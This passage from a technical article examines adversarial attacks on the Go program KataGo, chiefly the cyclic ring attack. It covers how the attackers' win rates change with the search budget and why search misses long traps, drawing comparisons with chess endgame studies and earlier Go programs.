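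| KataGo network | Attack | Adversary's win rate at KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Passing trick | 100% at 1; 15% at 8; none at 32 | |
| June 2022 | Original ring attack | 100% at 1; 97% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million | 40 |
| May 2023 | Ring, original adversary trained further | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 | 50 |
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512; sharp fall after 1,024 | |
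| December 2023 | Ring, trained against this network | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| December 2023 | Ring, ninth adversary from the nine-round experiment | 66% at 256; 36% at 4,096 | 50 |
| May 2024 | Larger rings | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 40 |
| Nine-round victim | Ring, ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
| Nine-round victim | Ring, fresh adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 270 |
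| Nine-round victim | Ring, adversary that opens by passing | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 300 |
| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | |

Wang and colleagues estimate that increasing an older KataGo network's visits from 1,600 to 80,000 makes it about 834 points stronger in ordinary play, or nearly 150 points per doubling. Against the most persistent ring attacks, the gain is only 30 to 70 points. Tseng and colleagues made a similar comparison by matching each victim against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. The victim needed a larger increase in search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat its copy.

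The December 2023 network provides the best comparison. It lost to both the gift and ring attacks, but only the ring attack still won often at 65,536 visits. In one such game, described on the researchers' website, KataGo's last chance came on move 210, and the adversary captured the ring seven moves later. In a game with the larger rings, the gap was 35 moves, from move 198 to move 233. In a game that Pelrine won with larger rings against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it was 21 moves.

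Differences in training complicate the comparison. The gift adversary started from an earlier stage of training than the ring-building adversary and received less than half as much training in total. Tseng and colleagues think either difference could affect how well an attack holds up. Their adversaries trained mostly against victims using no more than about 1,000 visits. Some still won at 65,536 visits while others failed at 4,096, and the researchers could not predict which would keep winning.

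An attack that uses a ring can still have a short span. The fresh adversary's victim makes a bad connection and loses the whole ring on the next move. More search quickly defeated this attack, as expected for a short span, but 512 visits should already have been enough to catch a one-move error. The search may have missed it because the capturing moves had low priors. Under the simplified rule, a 512-visit search leaves moves with priors below about 0.8% untried. At 4,096 visits, that limit falls to about 0.3%. Tseng and colleagues do not report these priors, so this explanation is a guess.

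A large enough search can also change an evaluation abruptly. On the 11-by-11 board where the transformer misjudged a ring at 512 visits, its estimate of White's chances fell from 79.9% to 6.5% at 2,048 visits.

The adversaries could win without searching more than their victims. Against KataGo at 512 visits, the three adversaries whose attacks faded still won 13% to 29% of their games without any search. With 64 visits, they won 55% to 91%.

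The decline in adversaries' win rates may overstate how much KataGo's judgement improves. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves from the policy network alone, so its predictions become less accurate as KataGo searches more. Wang and colleagues tested an older adversary that instead simulated KataGo's whole search, and it won every game, but this method is far too slow against large searches. The 10-million-visit games, however, used 1,024 parallel search threads, which make KataGo weaker for the same number of visits, so that result may understate the benefit of search.

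### How far ahead are the traps?

Wang and colleagues tested KataGo's judgement separately from the adversary's skill by returning to the ten last-chance positions and giving KataGo larger search budgets. KataGo had lost the original games with 1,600 visits per move.

| Visits | Winning move ranked first | Undecided | Losing move ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
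| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search clearly helped, though not with every increase in visits. In one position, KataGo's top move was winning at 50,000 visits, undecided at 100,000, and winning again at 250,000.

Wang and colleagues also measured the span in 25 games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits and 25 that it lost with 10 million. The average was 6.36 moves in the first group and 8.36 in the second, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.014$). Six games in the first group had a span of only three moves, while none in the second had a span below five. This suggests that larger searches eliminate the shortest traps, so the adversary has to win with longer ones. However, KataGo also faced a later adversary in the second group, which had trained against much larger searches.

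Even short errors can be hard for search to correct. In the six shortest traps, each with a span of three, KataGo found the winning move in only two at 100,000 visits, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. It missed the last one at a million visits but found it at 2.5 million. In the depth model, three forced moves take about six visits even if each gets only 70% of the search, so something other than depth must have kept KataGo from the right moves. Low priors are a plausible cause, as is a network that overrates the ring until it is captured.

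At the other extreme, Wang and colleagues took five games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits at its last chance to avoid losing. It still chose a losing move in all five. They estimate that a billion visits is about a hundred times the search used in typical computer tournaments.

An opponent can lengthen a trap or hide it on purpose. If the stones around the ring have more liberties, KataGo has to start its rescue earlier. In another of Pelrine's wins, the decisive threat against the ring also threatened to capture other stones, which made it look like an ordinary move. KataGo played that game with 512 visits, and it still chose the wrong move in the decisive position when given 4,096. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits a move.

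### Can searching longer make a move worse?

A search picks the highest of many evaluations, so it tends to select positions that the network overrates. Suppose 30 moves are equally good, and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.10 too high on average. Searching further below each move and averaging the results reduces this effect if the errors in those deeper evaluations are independent.

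Averaging doesn't correct the errors in a blind spot. If the network overrates a ring, it overrates nearly every position that contains the ring, so the average over thousands of such positions is also too high. Search will then rate lines that build the ring above lines that avoid it. This could lead KataGo to build the ring, but Wang and colleagues note that larger searches might also build fewer rings for other reasons. Neither study measured how often KataGo builds rings at different search budgets.

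Exact solutions provide clearer evidence that search can make a choice worse. In the endgame problem where Husna and Müller found KataGo's search fixed on a losing move, that move started with a low prior and became the favourite only as the search continued. KataGo put White's chances below 40% after every move, including the winning one. In the problem where it abandoned a winning move, it rated both winning and losing moves highly. In both cases, the values barely helped the search tell winning moves from losing ones.

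A weaker network improved steadily on the same hard problems as its search budget grew, reaching about 60% correct at 102,400 visits, so the search method alone does not explain the decline in the strong network's results. Some of the decline may be due to chance, since there were only 22 problems and results varied a lot between runs.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, studied the same question in chess, where databases give the exact result of every position with few pieces. They tested Leela Chess Zero on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces, counting a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Even a small search of 400 visits reduced the number of mistakes by 98.5%, from 47,586 with the strong network's policy alone to 714.

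Haque and colleagues also sorted positions by decision depth. For a winning position, this is the number of moves by either side until checkmate. For a drawn position, it is the longest time to checkmate after a losing move. Decision depth is close to the span of an error. In the queen-against-rook endings they examined, search removed every mistake at shallow depths, even where the policy was often wrong, but left some at deeper ones. Among the deeper positions, the error rate did not rise steadily with depth. The policy also made more mistakes at depths with fewer positions, which suggests that rare positions are harder to learn.

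In some positions, the policy's top move was correct, but a small search replaced it with a worse one. In one position, the policy gave a winning pawn move a prior of 35.6% and a drawing king move 34.8%. The value network gave the king move a higher value, 0.146 against 0.105, and the program played it at every budget up to 1,600 visits. At about 2,200 visits, the tree was deep enough to confirm the pawn move's win, and from 2,700 the program played it. In another position, the policy and the value network both rated a drawing move highest, and search needed about 12,000 visits to correct them.

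Deeper search eventually corrected every mistake of this kind that Haque and colleagues examined. They studied chess endgames with at most four pieces, where a search can soon reach positions that the network judges well. In a large Go fight, a search may not reach such positions within a practical number of visits.

### Search traps before neural networks

The problem is older than value networks. Researchers call a position a search trap if a natural-looking move allows the opponent to force a win within a few moves. A program that examines every reply to a fixed depth finds all traps within that depth, but a selective search can miss even a shallow one if it neglects the single reply that refutes the move.

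In *Confirmation bias in neural nets?*, Uberdude describes a program from shortly before AlphaGo that had trapped some important stones. Its opponent tried an escape that any player past beginner level knows will fail, but the program answered incorrectly and lost the fight. Strong players almost never try this escape, so the network had probably seen few examples of how to punish it. Uberdude thought a little search would have prevented the mistake.

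Long capturing races were difficult for a different reason. Go programs began using Monte Carlo tree search, the ancestor of KataGo's search, in 2006 (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go*). Early programs evaluated a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it. In a race of six liberties against six, the first player wins with correct play. But if each side fills a liberty on half its turns and otherwise plays elsewhere, the first player wins only about 54% of the random games. The evaluation therefore rates a decided race as almost even, and the search has to follow the race to the end to correct the error.

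A value network can recognise the result of a familiar race without playing it out, but it can also be confidently wrong, as KataGo is with rings. The search has reason to examine both sides' moves when the estimate is 54%, but little reason to look for a rescue when it is 99% for the wrong side.

### The case for more search

On average, more visits make these programs much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that, compared with no visits, 8 visits added about 325 rating points to KataGo's 2022 network and 512 added about 1,760. With more search, ELF OpenGo also made fewer ladder mistakes, and added stones caused fewer blunders. Even the ring attacks in the table succeeded less often at higher search budgets.

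With unlimited memory and time, search would remove every error, because Go is finite and the search would eventually examine every relevant line. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that the amount of search needed is impractical. Ten million visits take more than an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, and the original adversary still won 36 of its 50 games against KataGo at that setting. If the gain of about 40 Elo points per doubling continued, KataGo would need roughly 17 times as many visits to win half the games.

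### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to make the search follow forced lines to the end before relying on an evaluation. If a program added 60 moves to every visit and evaluated each with the network, it could make only a sixtieth as many visits in the same time. At about 150 rating points per doubling of visits, it would lose nearly 900 points in ordinary play. The loss is much smaller if the program extends only a few lines or follows them without the network. But it must first recognise which lines are forced, and in a race with twelve liberties on each side, no atari signals the danger until near the end.

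Exact sub-solvers don't rely on the network's evaluation. KataGo's ladder code already does this for plain ladders, and a program could apply Müller's formula to simple capturing races. In the corner diagram, counting the liberties of the ring and of the stones inside it would be enough to identify the danger. Real fights also contain approach moves, kos and regions that either side can still change, so the code would need a way to tell when its count was reliable. Treating a wrong count as exact would create a new error. Like the ladder code, it would also have to run throughout the tree and would help only with a known blind spot.

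As Uberdude noted in the same discussion, finding an overlooked first move requires a broad search, while reading a ladder requires a narrow one. In the depth model, if a program spends a tenth of its visits on alternatives at every move, at most 1 visit in 560 can follow a 60-move line to the end. Exploring widely only at the root avoids this compounding, but it does not help when the neglected move comes later.

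moha objected that a good network should not need the narrow search, because training teaches the policy to predict the search's choice and the search should reject ladders that fail. This works only if the searches used in training read those ladders correctly.

Since version 1.11, KataGo has favoured untried moves more when the tried ones turn out worse than expected. This concentrates the extra exploration on positions where the search has already found a problem. It probably helps less with a long ring trap, because the tried moves look excellent until the search gets close to the capture.
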